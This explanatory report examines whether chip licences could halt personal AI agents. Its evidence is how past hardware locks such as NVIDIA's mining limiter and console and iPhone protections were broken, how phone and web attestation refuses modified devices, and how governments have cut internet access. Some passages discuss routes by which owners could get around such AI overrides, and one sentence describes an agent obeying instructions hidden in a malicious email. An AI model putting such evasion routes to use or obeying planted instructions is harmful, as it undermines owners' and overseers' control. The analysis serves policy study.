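NVIDIA has put a usage limit into home graphics cards before. In February 2021 it began selling GeForce cards that slowed down when used to mine cryptocurrency, and by May 2022 anyone could download a program that removed the limit from most of them. Makers of game consoles and phones have locked their products for much longer, and their locks have lasted from one day to twelve years. These companies mostly wanted to stop piracy and unapproved software, but an owner who wanted to remove a chip licence would face similar obstacles.

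### NVIDIA's limit on mining

Miners earn cryptocurrency by having computers repeat a calculation called a hash. In early 2021, gaming cards were well suited to mining Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, and miners bought them in bulk while gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA responded with Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a mining limiter that worked through the card's firmware and its driver, the program that operates the card. NVIDIA's stated aim, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, was to get more cards to gamers at better prices. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, adds that NVIDIA also hoped to move the large mining firms to separate cards it sold for mining. O'Gara and colleagues described the same commercial motive for chip controls.

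The first card with the limiter, the RTX 3060, went on sale on 25 February 2021 and mined at about half its potential speed. Chinese miners appeared to get around the limit quickly, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. NVIDIA then accidentally released a driver without the limiter, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) recounts. The company wrote a new version and extended the limit to other GeForce cards in May 2021. In August, NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered 70 percent of full speed.

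After some false alarms, NiceHash announced on 7 May 2022 that its software could restore full speed on every limited model except two. Digital Trends' *The last Nvidia GPUs have been cracked by crypto miners* reported that NiceHash later got those two to 90 percent. NVIDIA dropped the limiter that October. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* noted that new drivers for Windows and Linux no longer contained it, so owners could restore full speed with an ordinary update. The limiter had little purpose by then, because Ethereum had switched in September to a system that needs no mining.

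LHR may still have achieved part of its aim. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), so full speed returned only after the shortage had begun to ease. A limit that lasts a year might satisfy a company with a temporary problem, but it isn't enough for a lasting override. The partial bypass also suggests that throttling may be a weak control. If someone restored a throttled card to 70 percent of normal speed, an agent that normally writes 30 tokens a second would write 21, and its owner might hardly notice the slowdown.

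Unlike LHR, a licence check would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. NiceHash also had an unusually strong reason to keep trying to defeat LHR, because its customers earned money for every hour they mined. Few people will earn money by the hour from a personal agent, although a fraudster might.

### How long the locks held

*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists thirteen devices and, for twelve of them, how long the lock lasted before it was first broken. Michael Steil was a programmer from a project that brought the free operating system Linux to the Xbox. Half of the twelve locks were broken within three months. The iPad's lock lasted one day, and the lock on the PlayStation 3 (PS3) lasted nearly four years.

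The table below covers some of the same devices and several later ones.

| Device | Launch | First public break | Did the maker fix it? | Could ordinary owners use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | About a year later | Yes, by update, but other breaks followed | With difficulty |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Yes, by update, but other breaks followed | Yes, with a USB device |
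| First iPhone | June 2007 | 11 days later | Yes, by update, but other breaks followed | Soon afterwards, with downloaded software |
| iPhones from the 4S to the X | 2011 to 2017 | September 2019 for the checkm8 flaw; other breaks came earlier | Only in newer models | Yes, with a cable and a computer |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026 | The break does not work on later models | Not without soldering |
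| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Only in units made later | Yes, with a published guide |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | Limited break one day later; no full break reported by July 2026 | Not applicable | No |

The PS3 shows how a break can spread. In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, gained access to the console's hypervisor, the software layer that controls the rest of the system, but this did not give owners a usable jailbreak. In August an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners run copied games and homebrew (hobbyist software not approved by the console's maker). Other hackers worked out how it functioned and got the method working on several ordinary devices, so owners no longer had to buy PSJailbreak.

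The Nintendo Switch's NVIDIA Tegra chip had a flaw in its boot ROM, the permanent code that a chip runs first when it starts. Kate Temkin, one of the hackers who found the flaw, explained that the factory could make small corrections to this code, but nobody could change it after a device had left the factory (SiliconANGLE, 2018). The flaw affected every Switch then on sale, according to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds 'unpatchable' vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018). Corrected units reached shops within about three months, but PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) notes that tens of millions of consoles already sold could not receive the fix.

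Apple had the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the 8 and X (2017). Apple could not fix the flaw in those phones, but the models it had launched in September 2018 did not have it. The owner has to connect the phone to a computer and repeat the checkm8 jailbreak after every restart. Jailbreaks for newer iPhones have had to rely on flaws in the updatable software, which Apple fixes once it learns of them.

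Even when a lock has been broken, most owners may not take advantage of it. *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by the hacking group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), gave figures for Nintendo's Wii. Of 73 million consoles, 30 million had a start-up program with a known flaw, but the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running unapproved software, had only 1 million users. That is 1.4 percent of all owners, though it may leave out people who only played copied games. If owners of locked AI chips behaved the same way, the key holder would keep control of nearly all the chips.

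But a Wii owner could still play games without breaking the lock, whereas an owner whose agent had stopped would have a much stronger reason to look for a jailbreak. The Wii figure is therefore a better guide to a lock that the key holder rarely uses than to one that often stops people's agents.

Steil concluded that every popular system that allowed only certain software had eventually been broken. The record is biased towards this conclusion, because people attack famous devices and write about their successes. Nobody keeps a similar table of obscure locked devices that no one tried to open. The GameCube's rather weak protection lasted a year, which Steil attributed to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. The record can also make locks look stronger than they are, because it omits breaks that hackers keep secret.

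### How Microsoft protected the Xbox One

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a company can lock a mass-market device against its owners for many years. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who began working on Xbox security in 2011, explained the company's approach in a 2019 talk. According to an attendee's summary, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Chen treated the console's owner as the likely attacker. The designers therefore trusted only the main processor, whose circuits were too small for anyone to alter cheaply, and assumed the owner had tampered with the memory, the hard disk and every external connection.

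They wanted breaking a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that piracy would not be worth the trouble. An AI chip would need a different threshold, because its owner would compare the price of a jailbreak with the price of an unlocked computer or the value of the agent's work.

Microsoft also made most of the software replaceable. According to the programme entry for the RE//verse conference talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version of the system did not let an attacker decrypt or run later versions. Only the start-up code was permanent, and Microsoft kept it very small and protected it with random delays and circuits that detect electrical interference.

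In 2024, two developers released an exploit called Collateral Damage for the Xbox One and the newer Series consoles. It gave owners control only of the part of the system where apps run. One of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Xbox One Research reported in *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and removed the app the exploit relied on from the store.

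In early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that broke the Xbox One's permanent code. It gives full control of the console, and no update can stop it. Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) notes that it works only on the original 2013 model and requires the owner to remove parts from the circuit board and solder on a small controller. Someone may eventually sell a device that makes this easier, but the Xbox One is now an old console, and TechSpot (2026) judges that the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited.

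Microsoft's account of its competitors needs some caution. The abstract of the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) claimed that pirates had cracked neither the Xbox One nor Sony's PlayStation 4 in almost six years, but Kotaku says people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One two to one, so hackers may have cared less about Microsoft's console.

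### Room for hobbyists

Since 2016, an official developer mode has also let Xbox One owners install homebrew apps and emulators, which run games made for older machines. Kotaku cites the argument that this removed the main reason most people would have wanted a jailbreak.

Steil (2005) had made a similar argument about the first Xbox. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* criticised Microsoft for using a single lock against Linux users, hobbyists and people who copied games, because anyone in one group who broke it would open the console for all three.

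Steil considered the PS3 the best support for his theory. Sony let owners install Linux through OtherOS, and for more than three years nobody broke the console. Sony left the function out of a new model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with an update in April 2010. The update was optional, but owners needed it for online play. The first usable jailbreak appeared in August 2010, and in December fail0verflow published a much deeper break. The group said it acted because Sony had removed Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. Steil's table gives a figure of four years for the PS3, and the group's slides add a second figure of 12 months, counted from when Sony closed the console.

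Several readers of Steil's article objected that most console hackers really wanted to copy games. The PS3's history partly supports them, since PSJailbreak was a commercial product and Steil concedes that piracy seems to have been a major motive. OtherOS also helped the attackers, because Hotz used it to reach the hypervisor, according to slides from the University of Arizona. Allowing Linux thus made many skilled people less interested in breaking the PS3 but gave those who still wanted to break it a place to start. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, because the evidence comes from only two consoles and what happened with each has other possible explanations.

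The idea creates a problem for anyone designing an override of personal agents. Hobbyists with an AI chip would want to run whatever models and programs they liked. A lock that acted only on large groups of chips could leave them free to do so, as the permanent fallback in Petrie and colleagues' interim design would. But a lock meant to stop agents on single machines would restrict what hobbyists want to do, so they would have the same reason to break it as people who want to commit fraud.

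### Bans and failed licence checks

A maker that cannot repair a broken lock can still cut the device off from its services. In a 2018 report by Game Developer, the hacker SciresM warned that Nintendo permanently bans consoles with pirated software from its network. A banned console can still play games offline. Nintendo has since claimed the power to "brick" a modified Switch 2, which means making it unusable, under the console's user agreement, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*.

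Hackers found a minor flaw in the Switch 2 one day after launch, and in July 2026 a developer announced another that can be exploited offline on every version of the console's software. Neither flaw gives full control of the console, so an owner couldn't use them to remove Nintendo's ability to disable it.

The threat of losing online services is effective because console owners want new games and people to play with. SciresM advised anyone who wanted a hacked Switch not to update it, which meant giving up some of the console's uses. An agent's owner would lose less by jailbreaking a graphics card, because OpenClaw and its open-weight models come from developers who do not make the chip. The card could keep running them with an old driver, at least until a new model needed a newer one. Banks and other services might refuse to deal with a modified machine, but the chipmaker would not control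 that decision.

Licence checks can also fail for owners who have not modified their devices. Late on 26 July 2026, a licensing service that Xbox consoles rely on broke down. For about 16 hours, players on three generations of consoles had trouble signing in and starting games they had bought, including some on disc. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft patches Xbox bug that locked players out for 16 hours* (2026) reports that a bug in the consoles' own software made the failure worse. Microsoft made the software update that fixed the bug mandatory by 17 August.

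Microsoft said disc games should have kept working during the Xbox outage. The consoles' offline mode uses licences already stored on the machine, but some consoles could not use them correctly (Thubron, 2026, *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped physical games*). Similarly, the long-lasting chip licences that Petrie recommends would not help if a chip failed to recognise a licence it already had. A household would then lose its agent even though nobody had decided to stop it.

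### Anti-circumvention law

In the United States, removing a lock can be illegal even when the owner does it at home. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids making or distributing tools for doing so. A person who breaks these rules wilfully and for profit can face up to five years in prison for a first offence.

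Companies and prosecutors have mainly used the law against people who publish or sell jailbreaks. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January 2011, and Hotz settled a few months later, but the PS3's secrets were already online. In 2022 a federal court sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for his part in a business that sold devices for jailbreaking the Switch and other consoles. Such cases can discourage companies from selling easy-to-use jailbreaking products, which matters if most owners are unwilling to solder, but they do less to stop the spread of a free program that anyone can download from another country.

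Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumventing digital locks. Phone owners have had an exemption for jailbreaking since 2010, and later rounds added tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. The current exemptions run until October 2027. The Librarian refused a jailbreaking exemption for consoles in 2012 but later allowed a narrow exemption for repairing their disc drives. These exemptions cover what owners do themselves but not distributing tools, so an owner may be free to use a program that its developer had no right to share.

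No jailbreaking exemption covers graphics cards, but an owner might not need one, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyrighted works and a chip licence would restrict computation. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court declined to apply the Act to a chip that let printers accept another company's toner cartridges. A chipmaker could still argue that its firmware is copyrighted and that the owner broke the protection around it. If Congress required chip licences, it could avoid this dispute by making it an offence to remove the lock.

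### What an expiring licence changes

A jailbroken console needs no further approval to keep working, whereas a chip licence expires and the key holder can refuse each renewal. Whether a refusal has any effect depends on what the jailbreak did to the chip.

Suppose a hacker publishes a program on 1 March that uses a firmware flaw to remove the licence check from a popular graphics card. Each licence lasts 30 days. The chipmaker releases a fix on 15 March, and from then on the key holder signs licences only for cards that can prove they have it. The last licences for the old firmware expire in mid-April, when any card whose lock still works will stop unless it has the fix. A console maker cannot set such a deadline for an owner who keeps the console offline.

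Anyone who ran the program before installing the fix would no longer need a licence, so refusing them one would have no effect. Owners would have had about six weeks to run it. If the flaw were in the card's permanent start-up code, as it was in the Switch, the chipmaker could correct it only in cards it had not yet made, and owners of existing cards could run the program at any time.

Refusing to issue licences would work better against a trick that left the lock running. For example, if thousands of owners copied one chip's identity to request licences, the key holder could stop signing licences for that identity, and all their cards would halt when the current ones ran out.

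Most owners would probably have no reason to look for a jailbreak until the key holder refused them. For an owner who was refused in May, the March jailbreak would no longer work, because the card would already have the fix and would reject the older firmware. That owner would have to wait for a new jailbreak or find another machine.

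## Device attestation: how modified phones and browsers are refused service

Even after someone unlocks a device, others can refuse to accept it. Google lets people who buy its Pixel phones unlock them and install another operating system without a jailbreak. The phone still makes calls, takes photographs and runs most apps, but a banking app may not work on it. When the bank requests attestation, the phone correctly reports software that the bank does not accept, so the bank refuses service without disabling anything on the phone.

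Banks, shops and other people's agents could refuse to deal with an agent on a home computer, just as services refuse modified phones and browsers. They could do this without a lock in the computer's chip.

### One check by a banking app

Suppose someone with an Android phone wants to send 500 euros. The bank uses Google's Play Integrity service. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, describe it as a way to verify that a request comes from an unmodified app, installed by Google Play, on a certified Android device. A typical check has five steps:

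1. The bank's server generates a random number for this transfer, and the app passes it to Google's software on the phone.
2. The phone's security hardware signs a statement about how the phone started, using a key that Google supplied. The statement covers whether the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) is locked and whose signature the operating system carries.
3. The phone sends this evidence to Google's servers, which check it and return a signed, encrypted verdict.
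4. The app forwards the verdict to the bank, which checks that it belongs to this transfer.
5. The bank sends the money, asks for more proof of identity, or refuses.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of verdict. The basic level shows only that the check took place on a physical Android device, whose bootloader may be unlocked. The device level requires a locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the phone's manufacturer. The strong level also requires a security update within the last year.

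Google points out, accurately, that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, since app developers decide what to do with a verdict. But when a bank's app refuses a payment based on a verdict, nobody takes full responsibility to the phone's owner, because Google didn't refuse the payment and the bank relied on Google's judgement of the phone.

The owner cannot get around the check by editing the app, because the bank reads the verdict on its own server. A forger would need a signing key from some phone's security hardware. Such keys do leak, according to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, but Google can revoke them. Google also changes the verdicts of particular devices when it sees excessive activity or signs of a stolen key, so a key shared by thousands of owners would probably not work for long.

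### From SafetyNet to hardware-backed checks

Google introduced SafetyNet in 2017 and launched its successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022. It announced SafetyNet's retirement that June and shut the older service down in January 2025. For most of this period, developers could choose whether to require evidence from a phone's security hardware. Android Authority reported that banking and payment apps often did, while less strict apps could still work on some modified phones.

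In May 2025 Google began requiring hardware-backed evidence for every verdict on phones with Android 13 or later. It estimated that this would change about 0.4 percent of device-level verdicts on average, and that the strong level would lose about 14.5 percent because of a new rule on security updates. Many of the phones that lost the strong verdict were presumably unmodified but no longer received updates.

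For *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) downloaded 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched the code to find out how many use these services. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Type of app | Apps examined | Contain either service's code | Contain Play Integrity code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
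| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 9.2% | 2.0% |

These shares are lower than the complaints about Play Integrity might suggest. Three-quarters of the banking apps with such code still relied only on SafetyNet, which no longer worked, so they evidently let users in without it or never used it for anything essential. More than half of the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years.

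The figures don't reliably show how many people get refused. An app can contain the code and never refuse anyone. Much of the code that MacDonald and Herwig found comes from Google's Firebase Authentication, a ready-made component for signing people in. On the other hand, a count of apps gives a tiny bank's little-used app the same weight as a national bank's, and a person with one bank needs that bank's app to work. GrapheneOS, an alternative Android system designed for privacy and security, calls its compatibility with apps "generally excellent" on its forum, but it keeps a list of the apps that ban it.

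### What the services gain

Banks want to keep criminals out of their customers' accounts, and shops want to keep out bots that create false accounts or test stolen cards. Attestation makes large attacks more expensive. Without it, a fraudster can run thousands of imitation phones on a few servers. If each phone has to provide a genuine signature from security hardware, the fraudster needs thousands of real phones or a supply of stolen keys.

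Games use similar checks to prevent cheating. Battlefield 6, a 2025 shooting game, requires Secure Boot on PCs, a setting that makes a computer load only signed start-up software. The owner can turn the setting off but then cannot play. Google's guidance suggests that phone game developers respond more gently, by putting players with less trusted devices together on the same server.

Most of the published evidence that the checks work comes from Google, which provides them. Google (2024) said that apps using Play Integrity features had 80 percent less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. But developers who adopt Play Integrity probably care more about security than other developers do, and MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps that call the service combine it with other defences. Some of the difference may come from those defences, so the 80 percent figure does not show how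 much unauthorised usage attestation itself prevents.

Like measurements taken at a chip, the checks do not detect intent, so they will still pass a payment that a fraudster has talked someone into making.

### Approved makers and secure systems

The device-level verdict can reject a well-protected phone and accept a poorly protected one. A certified phone that missed its last two years of security updates can still pass, because that level doesn't require updates. A fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails because the system doesn't carry a certified manufacturer's signature. The GrapheneOS project concludes that apps using the service enforce Google's business interests and not security. The project is not neutral, but Google's definitions support its complaint about which phones pass.

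The same security hardware can support a more open check. Android lets an app read the signed statement directly, including a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. A bank could add GrapheneOS's fingerprints to its list of accepted systems without needing Google's verdict.

The Swiss government chose this approach for the app that will hold its electronic identity card. According to the Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025), it dropped a plan to use Play Integrity because of concerns about data protection, dependence on Google and people's freedom to choose their software. The app instead requires:

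- a locked bootloader and an operating system signed by the manufacturer or with another trusted key;
- a sufficiently recent version of the operating system and its security updates;
- a valid hardware key that nobody has revoked;
- an app signature that matches the government's.

This would admit people who use a recognised alternative system, but not every owner could run the system they chose. Someone who changed one line of GrapheneOS and signed the result at home would have full control of the phone but fail the check, because nobody had approved their key.

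Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet und NFC-Zahlung* reports that four European suppliers of Google-free phone systems, including Volla and Murena, will inspect and certify each other's devices under UnifiedAttestation, a new standard at an early stage. GrapheneOS objects that the project would replace one gatekeeper with another, and wants the European Union to ban such attestation. Motorola may help its case more, because banks might find it harder to ignore a phone from a familiar brand. The company plans to sell a phone with GrapheneOS in 2027, according to Clubic's *Après la France, GrapheneOS quitte le Brésil*.

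### European identity and age-check apps

A person can change banks, but avoiding the government's identity app is much harder if public services require it. Member states of the European Union are introducing digital identity wallets, which are phone apps for proving one's identity. The Dutch organisation Waag reports that the Netherlands and Italy use Google's Play Integrity unconditionally, so their wallets can exclude people whose phones run Google-free operating systems.

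Waag also claims that the EU's technical framework recommends Google's service. The European Commission denies this in a letter of 12 August 2026, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, stating that the rules neither mandate nor recommend any particular company's integrity service. Wallet providers must be able to establish that each copy of a wallet is authentic and uncompromised, and must revoke a copy's approval if that changes. Each member state decides how to do so. The letter is better evidence than Waag's article of what the EU rules require, but it does not contradict Waag's account of the Dutch and Italian apps.

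A separate EU project for age checks has an app that lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or date of birth. In July 2025 Biometric Update reported that, according to the project's published code, future versions would include checks by Google and Apple. After criticism, the developers softened this plan. The EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Production Hardening* (2026), a guide for organisations that release their own version, tells them to consider these checks and warns that aggressive blocking can exclude legitimate users.

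The project still requires keys to be stored in security hardware, as one of its maintainers confirmed in Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026). A phone can meet this requirement without a server approving its whole operating system. Another rule may restrict owners more. Organisations that issue proofs of age should give them only to apps on a list that the Commission maintains. A programmer can therefore improve the published code and install it on a phone, but may be unable to get a proof of age.

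### Attestation in the browser

An agent on a desktop computer will mostly deal with websites, where attestation has made slower progress. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity. A website would request a signed verdict from the visitor's browser about the software and device it was running on, then decide whether to serve the page. Google expected websites to use it against fake social media activity, automated ad clicks, mass account creation, password guessing and cheating in browser games.

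According to 9to5Google, critics said Google's proposal would bring DRM, the technology that restricts copying of films and music, to the open web. Google's position in the browser market made the proposal especially contentious. The company intended to build the prototype in Chromium, the code beneath Chrome, Edge, Brave and Vivaldi. EFF, an American digital rights group, has pointed out that Google began in 1998 on a web where any server could exchange data with any program. If attestation had been widespread then, many sites might have refused a new search company's software.

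Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would remove the code from Chromium. Google (2023) announced a narrower trial for web content shown inside Android apps. The withdrawal is evidence that public opposition can stop such a plan, at least while few websites depend on it.

Apple already had a comparable system. A website that suspects a visitor of being a bot can ask for a Private Access Token instead of showing a puzzle. Apple vouches for the device, another company issues the token, and the website learns that the visitor has a genuine Apple device without learning which one. WinBuzzer (2023) said Apple's system met less opposition because Safari, Apple's browser, had a smaller market share. A website that admitted only Apple devices would lose most of its visitors, so websites usually show a puzzle to visitors without a token instead of refusing them.

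By 2026, attestation was also spreading to desktop computers. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, notes that Apple is bringing App Attest to the Mac with macOS 27. Developers already use it on iPhones to check that requests to their servers come from a genuine copy of their app. One developer welcomed it as a way to protect his app's AI features. An agent that contacted such a server without going through the official app would fail the check, even if its owner had paid for the service.

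### How websites recognise agents

On 22 April 2026, Google launched a product that lets websites control access by AI agents. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes how a business can measure AI agents' activity on its site and allow or block them according to their identity, type of automation and risk score. The product extends reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used test for bots, and existing reCAPTCHA customers received it automatically. Google says its fraud detection protects more than 14 million domains. Many sites could therefore start refusing agents by changing a setting.

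The product recognises agents partly through two industry standards, Web Bot Auth and SPIFFE. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests, and its operator publishes the public key for checking the signatures. SPIFFE gives programs an identity document that other programs can verify. Zhen does not present either as proof of the agent's hardware. A Web Bot Auth signature shows that the sender has a certain key, which would work on an H100, a gaming card or a machine with no AI chip.

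Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a similar scheme called signed agents. Tsai quotes a critic who calls it an "allowlist for the open web" because developers have to apply to Cloudflare to be included. Someone running OpenClaw at home could create a key in seconds, but a website would have no particular reason to trust it. A large company's shopping agent would have a known operator whom the shop could contact or sue. As with phones, websites might favor a well-known company's agent over one run by a more careful owner.

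With Google's product, a website can also respond to a suspicious-looking visitor by displaying a QR code for a person to scan with a phone. According to Google's support page, this requires an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play services, or an iPhone or iPad. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out that this is a difficulty for people with Google-free phones.

Suppose an agent on a desktop computer is ordering printer paper when the shop displays a QR code, and the agent has to ask its owner for help. If the owner's phone lacks Play services, the order may fail, even though the agent doesn't run on the phone. In July 2026 Google still described the QR check as experimental and offered visual and audio puzzles as alternatives. A shop that wanted to keep agents out would have reason to prefer the QR code, because an AI model may be able to solve the puzzles.

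### A self-hosted agent without approval

There is no public evidence that any bank or shop yet requires an agent's AI chip to prove which model it runs. Many owners could not meet such a requirement, because NVIDIA offers GPU attestation mainly on its data-centre chips, and a list of approved models would exclude any that an owner had adapted. An accountancy firm might also use an agent that exchanged documents only with attested agents. A client's unattested agent could still draft emails, but the client would have to send tax papers to the firm manually.

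Banks would have some reason to ask for attestation, because a customer's agent might obey instructions hidden in a malicious email and an approved version might resist them better. But attestation would prove only which software was running, and the approved software could be deceived too. Banks could instead limit what an agent may spend or ask the owner to confirm each new payee. These measures would protect the account whatever the agent ran on, and banks can introduce them without waiting for new chips.

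Unlike a chip lock, refusal of service leaves the owner with a working agent. A refused agent can still sort photographs, search old letters and write a news brief from any site that remains open, but it can't do errands that need another party's consent. Some people want an agent mainly for those errands, and they might switch to an approved one even though their own still worked. The services would then have changed which software these people use without disabling anything.

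The owner also has less to attack, since jailbreaking the graphics card would not change a decision made on the bank's server. A government that wanted to restrict home agents could order banks and large shops to accept only approved ones. Most of the effect would come as soon as those businesses changed their systems, rather than years later when people had replaced their hardware. Banks could also apply such a rule to a single person, because they know whose account an agent is trying to use.

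Owners could get around some refusals by having the agent operate a certified phone. The phone would attest truthfully to its own software, and the bank might not realise that a model on another machine was choosing what to tap. Play Integrity can report apps that capture the screen or draw over it, which would expose some versions of this workaround. A fraudster could afford many second-hand phones, and someone who wanted help with household bills might manage with one, but would risk having the bank close the account.

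## The record of government internet shutdowns

Many states can already order phone and internet companies to cut people off. How they have used this power is the best evidence of whether a state that could refuse chip licences would refuse them to ordinary people. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption that makes the internet, or a service such as WhatsApp, unusable for a particular population or place.

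### How often governments cut the connection

The digital rights organisation Access Now has tracked internet shutdowns since 2016 with KeepItOn, an international coalition of campaign groups. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The totals were 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the leading trigger for the third year in a row.

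| Trigger in 2025 | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Some shutdowns have two triggers; six of the election shutdowns, for example, also count as protest shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. Myanmar and India together had just over half the world total. Pankaj reports in *Internet Shutdowns Dip But India Still Ranks 2nd Globally* that India's share fell from 63 percent in 2020 to 21 percent in 2025.

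About three-quarters of the world's countries had no recorded shutdown in 2025, although many of them could have ordered one. Global Voices' *Civil society questions decree that could block access to telecommunications networks* (2026) quotes a researcher on a Mozambican decree that lets the state suspend telecommunications for up to 48 hours without a court order. He points out that France, Brazil and the United States also have legal means of restricting communications. In his view, the problem is how a government applies such a power, and the uneven figures support this view.

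Shutdowns may also spread between neighbouring countries. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) examines countries with no earlier shutdown on record. If a bordering country had a shutdown in the previous year, the chance of a first shutdown was 9.5 percent, compared with about 1 percent otherwise. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so this doesn't prove that governments copy each other.

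These numbers depend on how people count. The KeepItOn coalition combines network measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and it revises its totals as more evidence arrives. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025) reported the coalition's first figure for 2024 as 296, and the coalition has since added eight. The increase of nine in 2025 is hardly larger than that revision.

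The two organisations also count shutdowns differently. Access Now treats each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 cover 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre list 59 exam shutdowns worldwide that year, against Access Now's 11. For all causes, Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* gives 916 shutdowns in seven years, while Access Now has 906 in just the last three. Access Now also records shutdowns by where people lost service, even if a foreign force caused them, as happened with 18 shutdowns in 2025. The data is good evidence that some governments repeatedly shut down the internet, but much weaker evidence of a precise trend.

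### Egypt, Kashmir, Uganda and Iran

Egypt's government cut most of the country off from the internet shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. It ordered the main providers to disconnect, though one that served the stock exchange stayed online until 31 January. Service returned on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

India cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, when it revoked the region's autonomy. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre put the length of this shutdown at more than 550 days, the longest on record in a democracy. In January 2020 the authorities restored slow mobile internet, but only for a list of approved websites, initially 153. They dropped the list that March and restored fast mobile internet in February 2021.

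Uganda's regulator ordered all mobile operators and internet providers to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, two days before a general election. Officials had publicly denied planning a blanket shutdown (Kobare, 2026, *When Big Tech becomes a tool of state control in Kenya*). Uganda also ordered the American satellite company Starlink to stop its service because it had no licence, and Starlink disabled its terminals in the country.

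Iran's methods have become more selective. In 2019 the authorities mainly withdrew routing announcements, the messages that tell other networks how to reach Iranian ones. IODA, a project that measures internet outages from outside the affected country, describes this as a "blunt force" tool in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). During protests in 2022 the authorities shut down only mobile networks, and only at night. By 2025 they could block most foreign traffic while letting approved connections through.

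At 8 p.m. on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran shut down the internet. Only about 3 percent of the networks that IODA probes still responded. Even the domestic network, which normally connects Iranians to services inside the country, was disrupted for ten days. Access to the global internet began to return after nearly 20 days.

The second blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and it lasted 88 days. This time the domestic network allowed banking and deliveries to continue, according to The National's *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout* (2026). Some officials and other favoured users had "white SIM cards" with access to the global internet. In April the government formally introduced Internet Pro, a paid service for approved users. According to IPinfo, these users include academics, registered freelancers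 and holders of commercial cards.

President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy on 12 May, and on 25 May it voted nine to two to restore access. An administrative court suspended the committee's authority the next day, but the reconnection went ahead, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). By then Iranians had been offline for more than 110 of the year's first 147 days, by heise's count in *Welcome back!*.

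The shutdown may not have ended there. Foreign traffic had recovered to only about 60 percent of its earlier level by 28 May, and ACLED (2026) judged in early June that Iran was still far from fully online. In August, Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre described the shutdown as ongoing.

### Effects, costs and court rulings

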